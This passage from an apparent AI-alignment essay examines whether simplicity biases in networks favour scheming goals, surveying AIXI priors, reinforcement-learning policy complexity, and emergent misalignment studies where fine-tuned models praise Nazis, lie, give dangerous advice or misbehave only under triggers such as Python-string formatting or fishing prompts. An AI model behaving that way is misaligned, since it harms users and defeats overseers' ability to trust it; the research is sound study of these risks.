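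One can also rig a machine to favour any chosen string. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller (2010) starts with an ordinary machine and a string of a million coin flips, which almost certainly takes about a million bits to describe. He then defines a new machine that prints this string if its program is 0 and, if its program starts with 1, runs the rest of the program on the ordinary machine. The string now takes one bit to describe, and every other string takes at most one bit more than before. The same construction could cut the description of the head gardener's preferences from 400 bits to one while lengthening the description of the schemer's goal only from 40 bits to 41.

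### The search for a natural machine

The rigged machine looks unnatural, and Müller tried to justify that impression mathematically. The rigged machine can simulate the ordinary one with one extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to simulate the rigged one. If unnatural machines are generally hard to simulate, a random walk among machines should rarely visit them.

The walk starts at any universal machine, which receives random bits as input. After reading a bit, the machine treats the remaining input exactly as some other machine would, so the walk moves to that machine. If the walk eventually spent a stable share of its time at each machine, those shares would measure how natural the machines were. Averaging complexity over the machines, weighted by their shares, would give a measure that didn't depend on any one machine.

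Müller proved that a random walk over the set of all universal machines has no stable long-run distribution. He constructed an endless chain in which each machine is more likely than the last to lead to its successor. A walk that starts on this chain has at least a 28% chance of following it forever, which rules out a stable distribution.

Some smaller sets of machines do have stable shares, but one has to choose which set to use. For any set that works, Müller can produce another by renaming the outputs, for example by swapping the strings that stand for "coin" and "rightmost cell". He argues, but does not prove, that every attempt to remove the constant will face this ambiguity. His argument is weaker for a robot, because its camera and wiring determine which inputs stand for what.

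When a sequence is computable, a poor choice of reference machine adds at most a fixed number of prediction mistakes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that agents have no such guarantee. It studies AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

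"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" shows that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine that makes AIXI follow the policy as long as AIXI expects it to earn more than a small threshold. On this machine, a very short program describes a world that behaves normally until the agent departs from the policy and then gives no reward ever again. While AIXI follows the policy, everything it observes fits this world as well as the ordinary one, so its belief that departing would end all reward stays as high as it started. If the threshold is 1% of the maximum reward, the machine needs at most seven extra bits to run an ordinary program.

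One might exclude such machines by requiring short translators to and from a standard machine. Leike and Hutter reply that this only moves the problem to the choice of standard machine. They agree that their examples are unnatural, and they note that an agent that explores more is less vulnerable to a bad prior. Their results concern AIXI's beliefs about its surroundings, not the goals of a trained network, but a network's training is also vulnerable to a bad prior when two goals earn identical rewards.

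*Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) argues that choosing a reference machine is equivalent to choosing a prior. The argument relies on a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter about two ways to build an ideal predictor. The first is to feed random bits to a universal machine, which makes strings with short programs likely. The second is to give a prior probability to every hypothesis whose predictions a program can at least approximate, and average those predictions. If a program can also approximate the prior, the two methods produce exactly the same set of predictors.

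These predictors eventually learn any pattern that one of their hypotheses describes, but they would do so under any prior that gave every hypothesis some probability. Sterkenburg concludes that the theory does not justify a preference for simplicity. By the same reasoning, calling schemers simpler on machine U means adopting a prior that favours them, and only facts about networks can justify that prior. Ray Solomonoff, who devised the theory in the 1960s, spent years looking for an objective machine before he accepted that the choice was subjective.

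Defenders of Solomonoff prediction answer that predictions based on different reference machines converge as data accumulate. According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), this does not always hold for approximations that a real computer could run. A trained network is at best such an approximation.

### Whether simplicity is objective

Carlsmith suspects that many discussions in computer science assume "simplicity realism". On this view, some things really are simpler than others, whatever language is used to describe them, and the various measures of simplicity all capture this imperfectly. He doesn't want to assume this view, and he isn't sure when the constant matters to the argument about schemers.

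A realist can reply that different measures of simplicity often agree. Carlsmith has the same impression but says it could have many explanations. For example, people design programming languages for similar purposes, so they give short names to similar things. People also tend to compare very different cases. A million zeros take a shorter program than a million coin flips in any ordinary language, because the difference in length is much larger than the length of a translator between languages. Neither explanation is a reason to expect measures to agree on two goals that are only 10 bits apart.

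The realist has a better case in the video game. If the agent sees only pixels, then in most languages a short program can locate the right-hand edge, but recognising a coin takes a long one. But this agreement between languages depends on the form of the input. If the game gave the agent a list of named objects and their positions, finding the coin would be about as easy as finding the edge.

### The untrained network as the machine

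One way to avoid choosing an arbitrary language is to treat the network's architecture as the reference machine. Each parameter setting is then a program, and the random draw of starting parameters replaces the random bits. The complexity of a function f is −log₂ P(f), where P(f) is the probability that the draw produces f. A function with probability 2⁻²⁰ therefore has a complexity of 20 bits.

The same function can have different complexities in different network architectures. Judging by how often Bhattamishra and colleagues found five-bit parity in random networks, its complexity is about 15 bits for an LSTM and probably more than 21 bits for a transformer. The invariance theorem doesn't limit such gaps, because a network of fixed size can't run a translator for every other network. Even changing the activation function can partly reverse the order of simplicity, as it did with Teney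 and colleagues' collages.

Under this definition, "networks favour simple functions" is true of every network, even one that usually computes functions we would otherwise call messy. Carlsmith warned against this "trivial simplicity".

The definition can still yield predictions if someone measures P(f) before training, as Mingard and colleagues did for their seven-input networks. For the greenhouse robot, one could add 100 photographs of cacti in dry soil to the correctly labelled training photographs, then estimate the prior probability of the whole set twice, once with every cactus labelled "water" and once with every cactus labelled "don't water". The ratio of the two estimates would predict whether the robot would water cacti.

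For large networks, that estimate would rely on the wide-network approximation, which leaves out feature learning. The estimate also compares behaviour, so it could distinguish a schemer from an aligned model only if someone could list inputs on which the two models would act differently.

### The learned world model as the machine

The other proposal, which Carlsmith and *Conditioning Predictive Models* both use, is to measure a goal's complexity given the concepts a network has already learned. An agent that already has a concept of a coin then corresponds to the coin language, and one that already has a concept of the right-hand edge corresponds to the edge language. Carlsmith notes that "threat" seems a simple concept to people and "hydrogen" does not, plausibly because threats mattered more to our ancestors.

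This still requires choosing a machine to read the world model and pick out a concept. The length of a pointer to a goal depends on that machine, up to a constant. Since the pointers to two goals may differ by only a few bits, the choice of machine could change which goal is simpler.

The proposal predicts little in advance about an agent that learns everything from scratch, because the agent acquires its concepts and its goal together. If the coin is always at the far right during training, the agent may never need a separate concept of a coin. If the agent still runs to the right edge after the coin is moved, an observer can say that the edge must have been the simpler concept, but the observer would have said the same of the coin if the agent had gone to the coin instead.

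A pre-trained network has many of its concepts before developers train it towards a goal, so they can predict in advance which goal it will learn and then test the prediction. If the greenhouse firm started with a pre-trained vision model, it could measure how many labelled photographs the model needs to learn to recognise dry soil, and how many to recognise drooping leaves, before the robot watered any plants. If drooping leaves took 20 photographs and dry soil took 200, the firm should expect a robot that waters drooping plants, and a robot that watered the cacti would count against that prediction.

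## Does the bias hold for reinforcement-learning policies?

Counting labelled photographs might show which feature a vision model will learn first, but the greenhouse robot then learns from rewards, without being told the right action for each photograph. Nearly all the training experiments described so far used fixed sets of labelled examples. The prior over functions also applies to untrained agents, but it is much less clear that trial-and-error training preserves the prior's bias toward simple functions.

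### What changes when an agent learns by trial and error

An agent's actions determine what it sees next, so the data set S depends on the policies it followed earlier in training, and there is no fixed S on which to compare all functions. If the untrained robot tends to turn left at the greenhouse door and the cacti are on the right, its data may never include a cactus. The random starting parameters therefore affect both the first policy and the first data. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (2025) finds in a toy model that an agent with fixed random parameters keeps heading the same way, on a "ballistic" path, because the network's output varies smoothly. Two agents drawn from the same prior can learn from different data, which weakens the claim that training finds functions in proportion to their prior probability.

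Reinforcement learning uses rewards, which grade policies rather than simply ruling them out as labels do, so a simple policy that earns slightly less than the best one can persist for a long time. How long depends on how strongly training penalises the lost reward, which the simplicity prior does not determine.

An agent's mistakes also compound in a way that a classifier's don't. An agent with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without one, and a mistake may take it somewhere its training never covered. What it does there depends on how its network handles unfamiliar inputs. Mingard and colleagues found that SGD and random sampling agree on test images that resemble the training images, so their result is weaker evidence about policies than about classifiers.

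A small change in a policy can change everything the agent does afterwards. A robot that takes one different turn at a junction may spend the rest of the day in another aisle. Two policies can be almost identical as functions and still behave very differently, so a bias towards simple functions need not produce simple behaviour. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) cites experiments that found "cliffs" in agents' reward landscapes, where a slight change in the parameters causes a large drop in reward. One explanation for SGD's agreement with the prior is that it can reach large regions of parameter space from many starting points. That explanation is less convincing if a single training step can cause such a drop.

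### Ten thousand random agents

Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, came close to measuring the prior over policies. They drew the weights of small tanh networks from a normal distribution and tested the networks, without any training, on five standard benchmark tasks. They drew 10,000 networks for each of three designs, ranging from no hidden layers to two hidden layers of four units, and scored each network over 20 episodes.

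In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. More than 3% of random networks with no hidden layers solved it, which means averaging above 195 out of 200. The draw-and-discard procedure, which is infeasible for 10,000 images of digits, would need only about 33 draws for CartPole. Random networks with two hidden layers also solved a version of MountainCar, in which a car must rock back and forth to escape a valley. No random network scored high enough to solve any of the other three tasks.

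Oller and colleagues recorded the policies' scores but not their complexity, so their results show how common successful policies are but not whether the common policies are simple. The networks generally did better without bias terms, which are constants added to each unit's input. In the solved version of MountainCar, removing bias terms from the networks with two hidden layers raised the 99.9th-percentile score from about 0 to 73.5. A plausible reason is that, without bias terms, flipping the sign of all of a tanh network's inputs flips the sign of its outputs. This symmetry suits a task where the car should push in whichever direction it is already moving. Good policies can therefore be common because the network's design suits the task.

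Many networks with middling scores succeeded from some starting positions and failed from others, so even a network with eight weights can behave very differently between episodes.

*Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) measured complexity by writing policies as programs in a special language and compressing each program to estimate its length. It then compared these lengths with the policies' rewards. But this gives the distribution of programs, not of the policies that random networks compute.

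### How finely a policy divides its inputs

A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into linear regions. Within each region, every unit stays either on or off, so the network's output is a single linear function of its input. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) counted how many times an agent crosses from one region to another as it moves. They trained simulated bodies to run, walk or swim, using a common algorithm called PPO and 18 network designs with 32 to 192 units.

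Training seems mostly to have adjusted the rules within the untrained network's existing division of the inputs, rather than dividing them more finely where the agent spends its time. Cohan and colleagues took the fully trained agent's path and counted the region crossings along it for earlier versions of the network. The number rose by only about 50% during training. Paths made by random actions crossed regions about as densely as the trained agent's path did.

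Cohan and colleagues then trained networks by behaviour cloning, a form of supervised learning in which a network copies the recorded actions of a trained agent. These networks did not show the general rise in region density, and their paths crossed considerably fewer regions. They suggest that an agent's early paths shape the regions that later training refines, whereas a clone sees the full range of situations from the start. Differences in the starting weights may also have contributed. The clones followed shorter paths, so they did not behave exactly like the agents they copied. Even so, the comparison is direct evidence that training by reward and training on labels can produce functions of different complexity for the same task.

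The number of regions is a rough measure of that complexity, because two neighbouring regions add the same amount to the count whether their rules are nearly identical or opposite.

### Simplicity scores for agent networks

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) designed SimBa, a network for agents meant to have a stronger simplicity bias. It rescales each observation using running averages, adds a direct path around each block of layers, and rescales the result before the output.

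To score a design, they drew its parameters at random 100 times and gave each network 90,000 evenly spaced inputs, each a pair of numbers. They treated the outputs as a greyscale picture and split it into frequencies. The complexity of the function is

c(f) = Σ k × a(k) / Σ a(k)

where a(k) is the strength of frequency k. If nine tenths of the strength is at frequency 1 and one tenth at frequency 11, the complexity is 0.9 + 1.1 = 2. The design's simplicity score is the average of 1/c(f).

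Lee and colleagues compared 12 designs, each with about 4.5 million parameters, on simulated humanoids and dogs. The correlation between simplicity score and reward was 0.54 across all 12, and 0.79 among those that rescaled their observations. But removing this rescaling from SimBa raised its simplicity score and lowered its reward. Lee and colleagues suspect this happened because the score uses evenly spaced inputs, which are distributed very differently from an agent's real observations. If so, the score may not reflect how simple the network is on the inputs the agent receives. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how a network's predictions vary along paths that depend on the data. It reports that adding a penalty on this measure during training improves generalisation in several settings, including reinforcement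 learning.

Lee and colleagues also measured SimBa's score only on untrained networks, because an agent's data keep changing during training, which makes later comparisons difficult. They assume that a simple starting function leads to a simple trained one, based on earlier work largely about supervised learning. That assumption needs testing for agents. Rescaling also keeps a network's internal values steady, so it could improve learning without making the learned function simpler.

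The algorithm used in most of these experiments trains two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future reward. Performance generally improved with a larger critic but tended to fall with a larger actor. The actor is the policy, so SimBa's success with large networks is mostly evidence about the critic.

### From simple policies to better ones

Elliott and colleagues adapt the Bayesian account to agents. They use the factor e^(−nG) instead of the rule that data either allow or exclude a function. Here n is the number of episodes and G is the policy's regret, the average reward it loses per episode compared with the best policy. With a regret of 0.01, the factor is about 0.37 after 100 episodes and 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ after 10,000.

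Their theory also allows for data gathered by earlier policies. A recorded episode counts double if the new policy would have been twice as likely to take the same actions as the policy that took them. This works only if the earlier policies had some chance of producing every episode the new one could produce. If the robot never enters the aisle with the cacti, reweighting its records won't show how another policy would do there.

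They measure complexity by the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how much of the surrounding parameter space performs almost as well. Halving the loss of reward one is willing to tolerate divides the volume of acceptable settings by roughly 2^λ, so a low λ means that the policy is easy to hit. With enough data, the idealised learner favours the region where

n × G + λ × ln n

is smallest. This is similar to the accounting of Marty and colleagues, except that the cost of complexity grows slowly with the data. Suppose one policy has a λ that is 98 higher than another's and a regret that is 0.1 lower. The simpler policy is favoured until n / ln n reaches 98 / 0.1 = 980, which happens after about 8,900 episodes.

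Elliott and colleagues looked for such switches in a gridworld where a mouse has to reach some cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about 40% of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. During training, the agents switched abruptly from one policy to the next, and the average estimate of λ across 25 agents rose with each switch.

| Policy | Estimated λ |
|---|---|
| Move up or left at random, ignoring the cheese | 28 |
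| Head for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| Go straight to the cheese | 329 |

This is the best evidence so far that trained agents start with simple policies and adopt complex ones when the extra reward justifies it. But λ does not seem to track program length. The policy "go straight to the cheese" has a shorter description than the second policy, yet its λ is more than twice as high. During the last stage, λ fell gradually while the policy hardly changed, so λ must depend partly on how the parameters carry out a policy. The theory's main assumption holds when actions have predictable results. Elliott and colleagues leave open how closely SGD follows the idealised learner.

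Training by reward may also favour quick procedures, which is different from favouring short ones. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies simplified transformers that must follow a chain of links to its end. It proves that training by reward leads them to trace the chain efficiently, even though much less efficient procedures would also solve the task. This happens only if the training data contain enough easy examples that start near the end of the chain. Without them, the network barely changes even after an exponentially long time.

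### Simple rules and simple sequences

The prior over functions concerns a policy's rule from observations to actions, including what the rule would do with inputs the agent never meets. A simple rule can produce a complicated sequence of actions, as "keep your left hand on the wall" does in an irregular maze. A complex rule can also produce simple behavior. For example, a robot with elaborate rules for cacti will repeat its usual routine in a greenhouse that has none.

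*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures a policy's complexity one action at a time, by how much information the agent's situation gives about its next action. A policy that ignores its surroundings has a complexity of zero. When the researchers penalised this complexity, agents with simpler policies earned less reward in both of the environments they tested.

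*Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (Saanum, Éltető and colleagues, 2023) instead penalised the complexity of whole sequences of actions. One agent, LZ-SAC, loses reward for each extra bit a compression program needs to store its latest action after the previous ones. Another, SPAC, loses reward when a transformer trained on its past actions fails to predict the next one.

A simplicity penalty can affect behavior differently when it applies to sequences of actions rather than individual ones. In a grid whose shortest route alternates between up and right, an agent with a penalty on individual actions preferred to go all the way up and then right. Agents with a penalty on sequences took the alternating route, because a repeated pattern compresses well.

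On eight simulated movement tasks, LZ-SAC learned at least as well as a similar agent without the sequence penalty, and usually faster. SPAC got about 75% of LZ-SAC's reward on several running and hopping tasks, but it found simpler movements, in some cases holding a joint at a constant setting. In another test, Saanum and colleagues let an agent choose its first 15 actions, then generated the rest by favouring whatever compressed well, without further observations. This did better than chance, and in two running tasks it did almost as well as the trained transformer.

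Simple sequences evidently work well for running and walking, which involve repeating the same movements. But the researchers added a preference for simple sequences to the reward, so the experiment does not show that networks already have one. If anything, LZ-SAC's advantage suggests that the ordinary agent's bias towards such sequences was too weak. The choice of compression program also affects which movements count as simple, much as the choice of reference machine does for goals.

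### From policies to goals

None of these experiments compares the complexity of two goals that earn the same reward, and most use small control tasks. The gridworld comes closest, because an agent whose training stopped at the second policy would seem to have reaching the corner as its goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies which goal objects agents pursue in new situations, but it tries to predict this from the agents' training history.

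CartPole is small enough to test whether training by reward favors the same policies as the prior. Oller and colleagues evaluated 10,000 of the simplest networks in about three minutes on one 32-core computer. At a success rate of 3%, collecting 10,000 random networks that solve the task would take less than two hours. Researchers could then compare the policies of these networks with those of 10,000 trained agents, as Mingard and colleagues did for networks that classify digits. To extend the test to goals, they could use a small gridworld with a piece of cheese that is always in the corner. They would keep the random networks that reach the cheese, then move it. If trained agents headed for the empty corner about as often as those random networks did, the prior would be a good guide to which goal an agent appears to learn.

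## Does the bias hold for fine-tuned language models?

Agents in a gridworld start training from random parameters, so the behavior of random networks might predict what trained ones will do. Developers of language models usually start from a pretrained model and fine-tune it, which means training it further, often on only a few thousand examples. Fine-tuning makes only small changes to the pretrained parameters, so random networks are little help in predicting the result.

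### The pretrained model as the prior

The relevant prior is now the probability that a small random change to the pretrained parameters produces a given policy. Suppose we draw each parameter's change from a bell curve of width σ. A particular set of changes δ then has a probability density proportional to

exp(−‖δ‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖δ‖ is the norm of the change. Compared with leaving the parameters alone, the change costs ‖δ‖² / (2σ² ln 2) bits. A change with a norm of 10σ costs about 72 bits, and one twice as large costs about 289. In this sense a policy is simple if a small change to the model produces it, so its simplicity depends on what the model already represents.

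A policy's prior probability depends on both the norm of the parameter change it needs and how many neighbouring parameter settings produce the same policy, because the probabilities of those settings add up. If two policies need a change of the same size, the one that is more robust to random noise in the parameters therefore has the higher prior probability.

### Simple sequences before and after pretraining

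Pretraining greatly strengthens a language model's preference for simple text. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measured this preference in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They drew the model's parameters at random a million times and had each resulting model write a sequence of ten symbols from two tokens. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that generates it by repetition, so ten zeros have a complexity of 1 and 0101010101 has a complexity of 2. The random models wrote simple sequences exponentially more often than complex ones.

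Goldblum and colleagues then compared longer sequences, taking 100,000 sequences of 100 symbols from each source. Coin flips gave an average complexity of 98.36.

| Model | Random parameters | After pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

The random models' sequences are, on average, only about 0.36 less complex than coin flips. One constant sequence in every 270 would produce that difference, even if all the others were as complex as coin flips. The statistical test still gives a tiny p-value because the samples are so large. Pretraining lowers the average by 37 to 52, more than a hundred times as much. By this measure, nearly all of a pretrained model's bias comes from the text it learned from rather than its design.

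The preference extends beyond repetition. Goldblum and colleagues also built number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The largest version of the model favoured simple sequences more than the smallest did.

These tests examine the text a model writes, but a complicated rule can produce simple text. For example, a model that continues any pattern in its prompt will write simple sequences, even though its policy has to be complicated enough to recognise all those patterns. To find out which policies fine-tuning favours, we need to fine-tune on examples that fit more than one policy.

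### Bad advice that spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the user had asked for insecure code for educational purposes.

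The training examples fit at least two policies. A model could write insecure code and otherwise behave normally, or it could behave badly in general. Examples that contain only code can't distinguish between these policies, just as the first greenhouse couldn't distinguish dry plants from drooping ones.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) examines why models learn the general policy. A 48-layer model fine-tuned on about 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

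Soligo and colleagues found that adding good advice on other subjects did not confine the misalignment to medicine, even when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the examples. Reducing the bad advice to a twelfth removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

They succeeded by penalising changes outside medicine. The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. They applied it to the original and fine-tuned models' predictions of the next token on non-medical questions, and trained the model to minimise

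loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence on other subjects

With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. With a smaller λ, the model could seem narrowly misaligned, but its general misalignment reappeared when Soligo and colleagues scaled up the change that fine-tuning had made.

### Comparing the two solutions

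The model can therefore represent the narrow policy, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't find it. Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions in three set-ups that each modified only layer 24. One added a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers, to the layer's internal values. The other two used LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a frozen network. The rank-1 adapter shifts the values along a single direction, by an amount that depends on the input, and the rank-32 adapter can shift them along 32 directions.

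They first rescaled each solution to a range of norms and measured the loss on the bad medical advice. The narrow solution usually needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's.

They then added noise. If x is the change that fine-tuning made and y is noise at right angles to it, the noisy version is

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y

With ε at 0.6, for example, 80% of the original change remains. In all three set-ups, the narrow solution's loss rose faster than the general solution's as the noise increased. When Soligo and colleagues continued training a narrow model without the penalty, it returned to general misalignment. They also report that the general solution influences the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text more than the narrow one does.

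The general solution has both advantages under the prior described above, since it needs a smaller change and more of the solutions near it work. But it also fits the medical examples better than the other policy, so simplicity isn't its only advantage.

The general model's lower loss is surprising, because the narrow model has the same medical examples to learn from. This may be because a narrow model has to check whether each question is medical, and its loss is high when it misses one that is. Suppose the general model gives every training answer a probability of 50%, which is a loss of 1 bit. The narrow model gives 55% when it recognises a medical question, but only 0.1% for the 2% of questions it misses. Its average loss is 0.98 × 0.86 + 0.02 × 9.97, or about 1.04 bits, which is higher than the general model's even though it does better on 98% of the questions.

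I expect such misses to be rare, though, because language models recognise medical questions easily. Most people who have used one would expect the same.

A model could also treat doubtful cases as medical, which would not lead it to praise Nazis. The set-ups may instead be part of the explanation. A steering vector is the same for every input, so any restriction to medical questions must come from how later layers respond to it. That puts the narrow solution at a disadvantage. The rank-32 adapter can more easily make its effect depend on the input, and the general solution still did better there, but the gap might not be as large if training could change the whole network.

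The comparison also shows that a small change in parameters can produce a large change in behaviour. The narrow model behaves like the original on everything except medicine, but its parameters have to change more than the general model's. Even on medical questions, the general model's predictions had about twice the KL divergence from the original's that the narrow model's did. A prior that favoured small changes in behaviour would therefore favour the narrow model.

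### Looking for other solutions

A different training schedule might lead to a less harmful solution without raising the training loss. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, varying how the step size changed during training. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score. On 24 questions, the largest such difference in score was 16 or 17 points out of 100. It shrank to about 1.5 to 4 points on sets of 200 or more questions, so most of the original difference was probably noise.

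This result agrees with Soligo and colleagues' claim that ordinary fine-tuning leads to general misalignment. It doesn't rule out other solutions, since all the schedules minimised the same loss on the same data. The penalty on other subjects changed what counted as a good solution, which a schedule can't do.

### How far the misalignment spreads

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that a fine-tuned model's misalignment depends on how closely a question resembles the training data. If fine-tuning had taught the model to answer badly whatever the question, this resemblance should not matter. The researchers took 822 questions that people had asked chatbots and that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's activations, the internal values it computes for each question, and measured how far these were from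 the average for the training prompts.

After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew. The original models showed almost no correlation, averaging −0.07.

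The figure somewhat overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single question, because Li and colleagues averaged scores in groups of up to 20 questions and reported the result from the layer with the best correlation, although many other layers gave similar results. In the medical, financial and sports advice datasets, but not the insecure-code dataset, open-ended questions also tended to be closer to the training data, and such questions leave more room for a harmful answer.

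The format of the fine-tuning data matters as well as its subject. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions that returned the same advice, and made similar changes to other datasets. Changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. A model that had simply learned to give harmful advice should have been less affected, because the advice was just as harmful in code.

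Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated a question's subject from the task it sets. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), fine-tuned models on one combination at a time, and tested each model on all twelve. Misalignment spread fairly evenly between subjects but much less evenly between tasks. It spread easily between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling someone what to do.

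They also tested the influence of pretraining directly, by training a small model from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two valid answers, such as the last step of a sequence or the first, and they arbitrarily labelled the second kind "misaligned". They trained the model to give the other kind in every subject, then fine-tuned it to give "misaligned" answers in one subject and measured how far this spread to the others.

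On the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18% however common the second kind of answer had been in pretraining. On the hardest task, raising the share of such answers in the pretraining data from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled the spread, from about 7% to 15%. Askin and colleagues changed only the pretraining data, so this is good evidence that pretraining affects how fine-tuning generalises. Because choosing the first step of a sequence isn't evil, the results also show that a lesson can spread widely without any general concept of bad behaviour.

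### Learning when to behave badly

The policy "always answer badly" should be shorter than "answer badly if the question is about medicine" because it has no condition to check. But a condition may add little length, since 19 bits are enough to pick out one of 500,000 concepts. Suppose the unconditional policy incurs one extra bit of loss on each ordinary question in the training data. By the accounting of Marty and colleagues, 19 such questions are then enough to offset the length of the condition.

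Experiments by Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models do learn conditions when the training data require them. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard test questions. When told to format its answers as a Python string, it gave misaligned answers to 25.0%. With the same instruction, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code.

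In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the general questions they tested. When they asked what it would suggest to someone bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip.

In both cases the training data narrowed the situations in which the model misbehaved, but not the kinds of misbehaviour. Besides putting poison in fish recipes, the model sometimes gave misaligned answers when asked to choose historical figures for a seafood dinner party. So a lack of conditions in the training data can't be the whole reason that emergent misalignment is broad.

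Soligo and colleagues failed to confine bad medical advice by mixing in good advice, which seems to conflict with how easily models learn a condition. The models and datasets differed, but the choice of good examples may also matter. Ordinary conversations resemble the general test questions, so they give a model direct evidence about how to answer them, whereas good advice about finance or sport is more like the bad medical advice.

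### A goal, a policy or a nearby feature

There is little reason to think that these models have acquired a simple goal. In most of the tests, the model gives a single answer, and it can give a cruel one without planning towards anything. Its misbehaviour also varies with the wording and format of the question, whereas an agent with a harmful goal should pursue it whenever it has the chance.

"Always answer badly" describes the general solution better, and it explains why checking a condition might add to the loss. But it doesn't predict the effect of distance or the difference between tasks.

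The evidence best fits a third possibility, that fine-tuning strengthens features the pretrained model already has. A feature here is a pattern of internal activity that affects many related answers. If bad advice on different subjects depends on the same feature, strengthening it takes only a small change and affects questions near the training data most. The hard part is then keeping the feature from affecting other subjects, which the KL penalty had to do.

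There may be several such features. Soligo and colleagues had earlier found that models fine-tuned on different datasets shared a direction of misalignment in their activations. Li and colleagues confirmed this for some pairs of datasets. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the model trained on medical advice reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised the rate to 15.28%.

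Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment differs from adopting an evil persona, because models told to act evil showed almost no average relation between distance and harmfulness. That average is misleading because the correlation was −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another, so the instruction affected the models quite differently.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a rival account, in which narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. In support of this, Zhang and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions caused some broad misalignment, although the most downvoted answers caused more. But the fine-tuned models did not simply return to their pretrained state. On the larger question sets, their scores for individual questions had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the pretrained model's. Activations recorded before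 fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in scores, and the training data could account for much of the rest.

The word "nearby" explains something only if researchers can apply it before seeing which behaviour spreads. Li and colleagues can do so because they measure distance before fine-tuning. Their measure predicts which questions will draw harmful answers, but not whether a model will learn to be harmful in the first place. To predict that, researchers would have to compare the changes needed for several possible policies before training. Soligo and colleagues made this comparison for two policies, but only after training them.

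Fine-tuning may produce good behaviour just as easily. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned broadly misaligned models on good answers from a single combination of subject and task, and most combinations reduced misalignment almost to zero, whichever task had caused it. How quickly this works, and whether it lasts, is less certain. In *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of safe financial advice, and a second round of risky advice did not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, much of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again.

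## How the complexity of an agent's policy or goal can be measured

Hubinger and Carlsmith disagree about how many bits it takes to specify a goal, but neither has measured this. Most of the available tools measure the complexity of an agent's whole policy. A few instead test how well a given goal explains the agent's behaviour, and researchers could extend these to estimate how long a description of the goal has to be.

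### Compressing recorded behaviour

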